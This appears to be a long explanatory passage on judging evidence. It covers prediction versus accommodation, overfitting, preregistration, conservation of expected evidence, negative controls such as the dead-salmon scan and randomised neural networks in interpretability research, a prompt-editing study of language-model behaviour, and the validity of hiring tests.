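One of Worrall's examples is the naturalist Philip Gosse, who reconciled the fossil record with a recent creation by supposing that God had made the rocks with the fossils already in them. The general idea of creation doesn't imply which fossils should exist, so Gosse had to take that detail from the fossil record. Worrall says the fossils give someone already committed to creationism a very good reason to hold Gosse's version, but give no support to creationism itself. He calls support for a particular version, given the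 general theory, conditional, and support for the general theory itself unconditional.

Le Verrier likewise worked out Neptune's position from the orbit of Uranus. On Worrall's account, the orbit supported Le Verrier's version of Newton's theory only for people who already accepted Newton's theory. But when Galle found the planet where Le Verrier's version implied it would be, Newton's theory gained unconditional support. Gosse's story, by contrast, had no further consequences that anyone could check.

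In *Model-Selection Theory*, Steele and Werndl (2016) call Worrall's principle the no-double-counting rule and describe a case where it works perfectly. Two rival formulas each contain three unknown numbers. Three data points determine all three numbers in each formula. Both formulas then fit those points exactly, so the points favour neither. For a fourth point, one formula predicts 10 and the other about 11.1. The measured value is 10, which refutes the second formula.

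The rule fails when data contain random errors, as they nearly always do. Steele and Werndl discuss a study in which Willett and colleagues examined why the air became more humid between 1973 and 2003. One climate model included only natural influences, and another also included human influences. Willett and colleagues used the humidity records to estimate how strong each influence was, and the human influence was significantly different from zero. The records used to set the parameters thus also counted as evidence against the model without human influence. Steele and Werndl show that both Bayesian methods and ordinary significance tests allow this.

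Gerhard Schurz has suggested that Worrall's examples are so persuasive because they all involve a general theory that people could have fitted equally well to any data. Gosse's kind of creationism could have accommodated any fossils, so the probability of a fit was the same whatever fossils were found. The natural-influences model could not have accommodated every possible humidity record, and it fitted the actual one badly. On this reading, Worrall is right about theories that can accommodate anything, but for the familiar reason that they would have passed whatever the data were.

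### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober think accommodation is risky because it can lead to *overfitting*. Measurements contain errors, so a theorist who tries too hard to match the measurements will fit the errors as well as the underlying pattern. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), they suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

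Suppose a plant grows exactly 2 centimetres a day, and a gardener measures it, with some error, on each of the first five days. The table compares the best-fitting straight line with a fourth-degree curve, which has five adjustable coefficients and can therefore pass through all five measurements.

| Day | True height (cm) | Measured height | Straight line | Fourth-degree curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
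| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 12.0 | – | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 14.0 | – | 13.8 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 16.0 | – | 15.8 | −5.4 |

The curve matches every measurement, but it then predicts that the plant will shrink, reaching a negative height by day 8. The line misses most of the measurements slightly but predicts the later heights well.

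The gardener does not have to wait until day 6 to prefer the line. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how well a type of formula will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, which is two for the line and five for the curve. If the gardener's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 centimetres, the curve's perfect fit raises the first term by only 1.9, while its three extra coefficients lower its score by 3. The line therefore gets the better score.

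Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. If we can calculate the Akaike scores of both theories, we do not need to know who predicted what. But if we know nothing about how the two scientists worked, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and we have no such sign for Annie. If Annie is careful, her theory may still be the better one, because she had more data to build it from.

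A scientist who has only old data can also imitate prediction, by fitting a formula to some of the data and predicting the rest. Steele and Werndl give an example with six data points. One formula uses a single quantity to explain the results, and a longer one uses two. Fitted to all six points, the longer formula is slightly better, with a mean squared error of 84.8 against 86.3. They then leave out one point at a time, fit each formula to the other five and predict the missing one. The longer formula is wrong by 19.0 on average and the shorter one by 13.8. This procedure, called *cross-validation*, satisfies use-novelty because each prediction is for a point that was not used to fit the formula. It still counts the data twice, because the scientist goes back to all six points to set the final parameters.

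Such methods do not make real predictions redundant. Akaike's formula and cross-validation assume that future data will come from the same process as past data, and Douglas and Magnus argue that successful prediction is a useful check on assumptions like this.

### Does timing have any weight of its own?

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason and the data together give the hypothesis more support. In his view, if the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it first adds no support.

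Colin Howson made a similar argument in terms of probability. Suppose two general theories each start with a probability of 0.4. The first implies the observed result. The second has a parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which gives that result. The version of the second theory with that value starts with a probability of 0.04, so after the result it is still only one-tenth as probable as the first theory. The theory that predicted the result is more probable only because its rival needs a specific parameter value to imply the same result. The ratio would be the same if both theories had been proposed after the data were known.

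A thought experiment by Patrick Maher seems to show that timing matters. One person writes down predictions for 100 coin tosses and gets the first 99 right. Another person watches those 99 tosses, writes down the results and adds a guess about the last one. Their lists are identical, yet almost anyone would trust the first person more about the hundredth toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who had put the odds against anyone foreseeing coin tosses at a trillion to one should conclude that the first person has some method that works.

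Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now we would trust both people about equally, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. In Maher's version, we learn from the prediction that there is a pattern we have not noticed. Lange's example suggests that Keynes was basically right, and that timing is a useful clue when we cannot judge the hypothesis or the method behind it directly. Many philosophers now hold some version of this position, which they call weak predictivism.

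Syrjänen argued in 2023 that accommodation can equal or beat prediction, and Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* describes one way in which it might. A scientist who already has a hypothesis may be tempted to fake or adjust data to support it, but one who collected the data before thinking of the hypothesis could not have done this. Dellsén's example is climate science, where researchers often tune their models to existing records. Sceptics can accuse them of overfitting, but cannot reasonably accuse them of inventing the records to suit the models. Whether prediction is better overall therefore depends on whether overfitting or manipulated data is the greater danger in a particular field.

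The history of science has not settled the matter. The historian Stephen Brush concluded that physicists gave the bending of starlight no extra credit for being a new prediction. But he thought chemists did give Dmitri Mendeleev extra credit for using his periodic table to predict elements that were later discovered. Worrall and Eric Scerri dispute the claim about Mendeleev. Douglas and Magnus note that in many famous cases the theory both made striking predictions and explained well-known facts, so it is hard to tell what persuaded people.

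### Preregistration and registered reports

If timing is mainly a clue to how researchers found a hypothesis, it should matter most when readers cannot see how they found it. A psychology paper usually states a hypothesis and then reports a result that supports it. The researchers may have written the hypothesis after seeing the result, which psychologists call *HARKing* (hypothesizing after the results are known). They may also have tried several analyses and reported the one with a p-value below 0.05, which is *p-hacking*. A study that the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1959 compared many aspects of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. If a study like this made 200 comparisons and nothing was connected, about ten would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

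*Preregistration* is meant to prevent this. Researchers publish their hypotheses, design, stopping rule and analysis plan before they collect or look at any data. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses they planned.

With *registered reports*, the journal also makes its publication decision before the researchers collect data. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, the researchers first submit their introduction and methods. If the editor and reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish it whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

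Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis each paper tested received support in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Later comparisons have found different gaps. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023) matched each registered report with standard papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible, and counted every hypothesis rather than only the first. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. An earlier comparison, *Registered reports*, covers parapsychology, the study of alleged abilities such as telepathy.

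| Comparison | What it counted | Registered or preregistered | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypothesis supported | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Average share of hypotheses supported, fully or partly | 46% | 78% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Average share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| *Registered reports* | Statistical tests that were significant | 8.4% | 28.4% |

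The gap need not come from bad practice. Journals publish registered reports even if the hypothesis fails, so researchers may save their doubtful hypotheses for this format and also use it to repeat earlier experiments that they do not believe. O'Mahony's matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, since two papers on the same topic can test hypotheses of very different plausibility. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers judged registered reports more rigorous than standard papers and about equally novel. The rigor ratings are a reason to doubt that the hypotheses failed because of careless work, but the novelty ratings do not show whether the hypotheses were equally plausible, since a novel hypothesis may be either probable or improbable.

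Riskier hypotheses probably don't explain the whole gap, however, because a 96% success rate is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis in the standard papers had been true, tests with 80% power would have supported only 80% of them, and psychologists' samples are often too small to reach even that power. Part of the excess arises because Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support. Selective publication must account for some of the rest, but probably not all. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with only 48% of negative ones. Selection that strong would raise a 44% success rate to about 62%. Raising it to 96% would require positive studies to be about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones.

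Parapsychology provides a cleaner comparison, because its hypotheses are probably false in both kinds of paper. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests (8%) were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. In the standard papers, 66 of 232 (28%) were. If telepathy does not exist, riskier hypotheses cannot explain the difference, and selective reporting or poor methods must have produced most of it. This shows that these practices can have a large effect, but not how large their effect is in the rest of psychology.

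Van den Akker and colleagues' result is more puzzling, because preregistration alone should also discourage HARKing and p-hacking. One explanation is that journals still see the results of preregistered studies before choosing which to publish. Van den Akker and colleagues may also have missed a difference because, for the standard papers, they counted nearly every statistical result, including minor ones that the researchers had less reason to manipulate. *Study preregistration* did find a difference in parapsychology, where 16% of hypotheses were significant in preregistered work and 47% in other work.

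Whatever its causes, a success rate of 96% limits what a reader can learn from one more success. If half of the hypotheses in the standard papers were false, at least 92% of the false ones received support, so a positive report has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.09, about as weak as the wheat merchant's test with three days of drought. If half of the hypotheses in the registered reports were false, and 5% of those received support by chance, then 83% of the true ones did, which gives a ratio of about 17. Positive reports in the standard papers could be stronger evidence if nearly all of their hypotheses were true, but then readers already had little reason to doubt those hypotheses.

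## How can one check that a result is relevant?

Most readers of a positive report cannot work out its likelihood ratio and have no registered reports to compare it with. But they can still ask two questions:

1. What would the researchers have seen if the hypothesis were false?
2. What would they have concluded if the result had gone the other way?

Asking both questions is the *counterfactual check*. It works best before anyone knows the result, because afterwards people can easily believe they would have treated the opposite result fairly.

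The two questions reveal different mistakes. The merchant who withheld water for three days does well on the second question, since he would have counted a dead tray against the hypothesis, but poorly on the first, because most ordinary seedlings survive three days without water. A researcher might instead run an experiment that a false theory would nearly always fail, but be ready to blame the equipment for any failure. If the experiment succeeds, she still has strong evidence, and her habit of blaming the equipment does harm only when an experiment fails.

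Rough answers are often enough, since one can see that a false hypothesis would have done about as well without knowing the exact probability. But the first question, how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false, needs an answer for every serious way in which it could be false. For example, a long drought will show that wheat is not drought-resistant, unless a helper has been watering the trays at night.

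### Conservation of expected evidence

The second question rests on a short piece of mathematics. If H is true, then either the outcome E happens or it doesn't, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The last line is an average of the two possible final probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and it must equal the starting probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and it is a case of the law of total expectation.

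This holds for the merchant's three-day test. A pass has a probability of 0.915 and raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.3115, while a failure has a probability of 0.085 and lowers it to 0.1765. The weighted average is 0.915 × 0.3115 + 0.085 × 0.1765 = 0.3, which is the starting probability. A failure changes the merchant's probability almost 11 times as much as a pass does, because it is almost 11 times as rare.

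So nobody can design an experiment that will, on average, make them more confident of a hypothesis. For the same reason, the psychiatrist could not count both an accusation and its absence as signs of guilt.

Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court treated an accused woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, but it treated calm the same way. It also found her guilty whether she fled or stayed, since staying meant that the devil had held her back. Spee had met enough of these women to notice the pattern, but someone who followed a single trial would have heard only that a frightened woman had given herself away, which might have sounded reasonable.

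### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

In February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general Earl Warren testified to a committee considering the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Nobody had found any sabotage in the state. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", according to Digital History's *California Attorney General Earl Warren*. It convinced him that sabotage was planned for a particular time, as the attack on Pearl Harbor had been.

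Yudkowsky points out that if a lack of sabotage is evidence of a secret network of saboteurs, then sabotage would have to be evidence against one. Warren would surely not have accepted that.

There is something right in what Warren said, though, and it helps to separate it from the mistake. The table uses invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of no sabotage so far | Probability after |
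|---|---|---|---|
| There are no saboteurs | 0.80 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Saboteurs are waiting for a set date | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Saboteurs strike as soon as they can | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The quiet raises the probability that the saboteurs are waiting, given that they exist, from 50% to 83%, but it lowers the probability that there are any saboteurs from 20% to 13%. Warren had evidence about what saboteurs would be like if they existed, and he treated it as a reason for alarm. Masaoka, in *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942*, quotes him as saying that it was "just not realistic" to doubt that Japan had planned sabotage in California. Someone who starts out that sure may still be fairly sure after eleven quiet weeks, but should be slightly less sure than before.

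### Ways to misuse the rule

People who learn this rule sometimes apply it too broadly. Abram Demski corrects several such errors in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), including some of his own.

People can sometimes predict which way their opinion will move. The merchant can be 91.5% sure that the three-day test will make him slightly more confident. Someone who believes a universal law should expect to believe it a little more tomorrow, since a counterexample probably won't turn up. In both cases, the small chance of a much larger fall in confidence offsets the likely rise, so the expected change is zero.

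A test can be good evidence for a claim even if it could not have given the opposite answer. Demski sometimes looks around, asks himself whether he is dreaming, and concludes that he is awake. When he is dreaming, he almost never thinks to do this properly, so the test hardly ever gives the answer "dreaming". It is still a good test, because its value depends on whether he would have made the same observation if the claim were false, and in a dream he would usually have made no observation at all. So "the other way" in the second question of the check has to include getting no result.

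Demski also disagrees with people who think less of a claim whenever its author can't give a reason for it. Suppose an experienced nurse says that a patient is getting worse but can't explain why. That is a little disappointing if one expected a reason, but nurses often notice things they can't put into words, so the claim may still be more probable than it was before she spoke.

### "It would not have happened otherwise"

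The first question of the check resembles a condition for knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981. He held that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition *sensitivity*. It is not the same as a low probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false, though the two are easy to confuse.

To decide what would have happened if a claim were false, people usually imagine the smallest change to the world that makes it false. A likelihood instead covers every way the claim could be false, weighted by how probable each is. Suppose a visitor sees a famous painting in a museum. If the original were not there, it would be at the cleaner's, and she would see a notice on the wall instead. Her belief that she is looking at the original is therefore sensitive. But suppose cleaning explains only 60% of the times an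 original is missing, and in the other 40% a thief has left a perfect copy. Then she would have a 40% chance of seeing the same thing if the original were gone, and the likelihood ratio is only 2.5.

The difference can also go the other way. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gives the example of someone who leaves ice cubes outside on a hot day and, hours later, believes that they have melted. If by some fluke they hadn't melted, the day would still have been hot and the person would still believe that they had, so the belief is not sensitive. Yet the heat is excellent evidence that the ice melted. Suppose that half of all days are hot, and that ice melts on 99% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. Then the day was hot in 91% of the cases where ice melted and in 1.1% of the cases where it didn't, a ratio of about 83. The two answers differ because people who imagine that the ice did not melt leave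 the weather as it was, whereas someone who learns that ice has not melted will infer that the day was probably cool.

The likelihood is the right quantity for weighing evidence because it is the one in Bayes' rule. Asking what would have happened if the hypothesis were false is a good way to start thinking about it, as long as one considers more than the first alternative that comes to mind.

One should also ask whether the evidence, rather than the belief, would have been the same if the hypothesis were false. In an example of Nozick's, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would still have believed it. But she would not have had her actual evidence, which was seeing him walk in looking healthy. Nozick dealt with this case by adding that the person's method of forming the belief must stay the same.

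### Results that the instrument decides

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), Arthur Eddington describes a scientist who studies sea life with a net whose mesh is two inches wide. The scientist concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The absence of smaller creatures from the catch is irrelevant to this conclusion, because he would have caught none even if the sea were full of them. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and catching more fish with the same net will not help.

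The scientist also notices that everything he has caught has gills. This is better evidence, because the net does not sort animals by gills, so the next haul could prove him wrong. The rule about length will keep fitting every haul, so anyone who judged the two rules by their record would choose the worse one.

People often select evidence less completely than this net does. Demski advises working out how convincing the evidence would look after such selection, and then responding to the difference between that and what one sees. Suppose an advocate interviews ten independent witnesses and calls only those who support his client. Each would support the client with probability 0.7 if the client is in the right and 0.3 if not. Three witnesses appear. A juror who forgets about the selection will take them as evidence of almost 13 to 1 for the client. A juror who knows about the ten interviews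 will realise that the other seven did not support the client, and that the evidence is about 30 to 1 against. If five witnesses had appeared, this juror's odds would not have changed.

Demski admits that for some time he ignored arguments from people who were trying to persuade him. He came to think that this was also a mistake. A mathematical proof is still valid even if the person who found it never looked for a counterexample.

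### Testing the cases one expects to fit

People also choose their own evidence, and may not notice that they do. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each set obeyed it. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt very confident.

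A typical student guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Wason said each time that the set fit his rule, which was only that the numbers had to increase. Six students got the rule right with their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any.

The student's test fails the counterfactual check, because the student would also have heard yes to 8, 10, 12 if the rule were merely "increasing numbers". That answer excludes some rules, such as "numbers below seven", but it can't distinguish "up by two" from any broader rule that includes it. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished "up by two" from "increasing numbers".

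Many people took the experiment as proof that humans try to confirm their ideas when they should try to refute them. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that this was unfair, because testing cases one expects to fit a hypothesis, which they called a *positive test strategy*, is often the best way to find out that it is wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 kinds of mushroom are poisonous, and a forager's rule for recognising them also picks out 100 kinds, but only 50 of those are poisonous. If she has a laboratory analyse one of the kinds her rule picks out, she has a 50% chance of discovering a mistake. If she sends one of the other 900, her chance is 50 in 900, or about 6%. Positive tests, which check cases the rule picks out, are better here because the poisonous kinds and the kinds picked out are both a small share of the total. Wason's students were in an unusual position because every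 set that fitted their guess also fitted the true rule, so no positive test could have exposed the error.

Klayman and Ha are right that choosing a case one expects to fit a hypothesis is different from protecting the hypothesis. But positive and negative tests reveal different mistakes. The forager's positive tests can reveal only harmless mushrooms that she has been avoiding. To find a poisonous one that her rule misses, she has to test mushrooms she believes are safe, which may be worth doing despite the lower chance of success.

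### The dead salmon

Scientists can build the first question of the check into an experiment by including a *negative control*, a case they know lacks the property they are testing for. If the test finds the property there anyway, a positive result elsewhere is only weak evidence that the property is present.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a change in signal while the salmon was shown the photographs, and 16 changed significantly (p < 0.001).

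With so many tests, about eight voxels should pass that threshold by chance. Neighbouring voxels also tend to vary together, so false positives come in clusters that look like active brain regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a much more lenient threshold of 0.25. Software for this correction was widely available. But in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that only 74% of the relevant papers published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used it. At one conference session, 9 of 42 researchers had used it.

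The salmon result shows that a few active voxels are to be expected at that threshold even in a brain that isn't thinking, but it doesn't show that any particular study of humans was wrong. A good negative control differs from the real case only in lacking the effect being tested. The salmon was an easier control because, being dead, it also had no heartbeat and did not move or breathe. A method could correctly find nothing in the salmon and still mistake a person's pulse for an emotion.

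### Random neural networks as controls

Researchers who study neural networks can easily make such controls by keeping a network's structure and replacing its *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training, with random ones. The resulting network has learned nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this control to methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its classification. They randomised the network's weights one layer at a time and redrew the maps. The maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change.

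The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outline of the bird or other object in the picture. An edge detector produces similar images without using a network. Judging the maps by eye can also mislead with two other methods, whose maps still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomising even though their positive and negative values had become unrelated to the original ones.

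More recent work has applied the same check to *sparse autoencoders*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that is trained to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary of *features*. Researchers hope each feature stands for a concept the language model uses. To score a feature, they have one language model describe the text that activates it, then test how well a model can use that description to predict where else the feature will be active.

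Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and for random versions of the same models. The trained and random versions often had similar scores, especially for larger models. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh set of random numbers, which shows that the scores can be low.

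The descriptions of the random networks may well have been accurate. A random network still processes the same word the same way each time, so a feature can respond to one word and be correctly described as doing so. A high score is therefore not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly responded to one or a few.

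In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. If an autoencoder must learn the right features to score well, these partly random versions should have scored much worse than fully trained ones.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Partly random autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
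| Descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the three partly random designs is a weaker control than it sounds, because it lets each feature move away from its random starting direction until the cosine of the angle between them falls to 0.8. A feature can then have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other direction, so it can still learn quite a lot. The other two designs freeze one half of the autoencoder completely, so their good scores are harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

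*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. One applies the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and counts how many of the random ones score at least as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applies this test to *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell whether a film review was positive much better than by guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. Words such as "awful" are enough to reveal a reviewer's opinion, and a random network does not destroy that information. The result therefore means only that the probes gave no good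 evidence that training had added information about opinions, not that BERT lacks it. In another experiment, probes that predicted the locations of places from a different model's final layers clearly did better than probes on random networks.

Beating a random network still does not establish an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. If someone sets B to 0, the output still matches the input, so A seems to account for everything the network does. But setting A to 0 instead would have made B seem to account for everything. To find out that both places matter, one has to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which would not happen if only B mattered.

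### Editing the prompt

One can also test an explanation of a language model's behaviour by changing what the model reads. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) presents CHIVE, a system developed with Anthropic that does this. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, and another model searches the responses for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a separate model judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

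Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. One hypothesis was that the parameter names caused the error. If that were false, renaming the parameters should have made little difference, but when the agent called them a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The error came back with the names upper and lower, which also suggest a range, so the improvement did not come simply from using new names.

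Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on the agent's explanations, many of which probably miss something. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. With 30 responses before and after, an edit with no effect would reach 50 points by chance less than once in a thousand tries. They also try to remove edits that change several things at once, and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as the name of a character in a story.

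They then used these results to test interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. It predicted no better with any of the tools than in the control runs without one. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one of them explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

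The same kinds of tool had worked well on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. In those models, a strange concept that appears nowhere in the conversation can reveal the quirk. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt, where Claude can read it without help. This makes the comparison hard for the tools but fair, because a tool that only repeats what is in the transcript adds no evidence.

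Developers mostly use these tools on questions that editing the prompt cannot easily settle, such as whether a model believed it had permission for something it did. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such uses, but they point out that "it thought this was allowed" is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought otherwise. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them experimentally.

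Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models improved a good deal, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. To check whether the models had learned to introspect, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and on the same data about each other. A model with special access to its own workings should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but the other model did just as well.

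## How is a test shown to measure or predict anything beyond itself?

An employer who gives applicants a reasoning test wants to know how well each would do the job, and the score helps only if people who score higher also tend to work better. Someone who calls it an intelligence test also claims that the score reflects an attribute nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have studied how to check such claims for about a century, under the name *validity*, and researchers who evaluate AI systems have begun to borrow their methods.

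### Predictive validity

A *criterion* is the later or outside result that a test should forecast. For hiring tests it is usually a supervisor's rating of someone's work. *Predictive validity* is the correlation between the test scores and the criterion:

r = average of (z for the test × z for the criterion)

Here z is how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together.

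The correlation that researchers observe is usually smaller than the one an employer cares about. One reason is that supervisors' ratings contain a lot of noise, which no test could predict. Psychologists estimate the noise by having two supervisors rate the same people. The correlation between their ratings is the *reliability* of a single rating, and the correction is:

corrected r = r / √reliability

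Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) discuss the usual estimate of this reliability, 0.52, which some psychologists think is too low. A lower reliability means a larger correction, so an observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.36 if the reliability is 0.60, and 0.39 if it is 0.52.

The other reason is *range restriction*. Employers learn how well people work only by hiring them, and the people they hire may have more similar scores than the people who applied. Height hardly predicts who will score most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall, but it would matter a good deal if teams picked players at random from the street. If U is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees, the correction is:

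corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

### How well do cognitive tests predict job performance?

For over twenty years the standard figure for cognitive ability tests was 0.51, from a review that Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. It came from studies by the US Employment Service, in which test scores had an average correlation of 0.28 with supervisors' ratings. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, which raised the figure to 0.36. He then estimated that scores varied about 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, which raised it to 0.51. (With these rounded numbers, the formula gives 0.50.)

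Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accepted the first correction and rejected the second. Employers in these studies had not used the test to hire people, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only through another method correlated with the test. Suppose an employer hires the top half of applicants. If the employer ranks them by the test itself, the standard deviation of scores falls to 0.60 of its value among all applicants, and U is 1.67. If the employer ranks them by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.92, and U is about 1.09. For U to reach 1.5, the other method would have to correlate at least 0.80 with the test. The highest correlation that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods was about 0.50.

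They therefore left out the correction for range restriction. They also included jobs at every level of complexity, whereas Schmidt and Hunter had used only the middle level. They added newer American studies and two European reviews. The result was 0.31.

Correlations are easier to picture as probabilities. If test scores and job performance are both normally distributed, the probability that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the job is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The table applies this formula to several estimates, some of them from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

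| Predictor | Validity | Chance of being in the top half on the job, for someone in the top half on the predictor | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive test, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% | 2.0 to 1 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Cognitive test, revised estimate | 0.31 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Cognitive test, studies since 2000 | 0.23 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 52% | 1.1 to 1 |

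Half of all applicants would be in the top half on the job, so the prior odds are even and the last column also gives the likelihood ratio. Even at a correlation of 0.51, being in the top half on the test is weak evidence that a particular person would be in the top half on the job. An employer who can be more selective does better. Among people in the top tenth on the test, about 84% would be in the top half on the job at a correlation of 0.51, and about 71% at 0.31.

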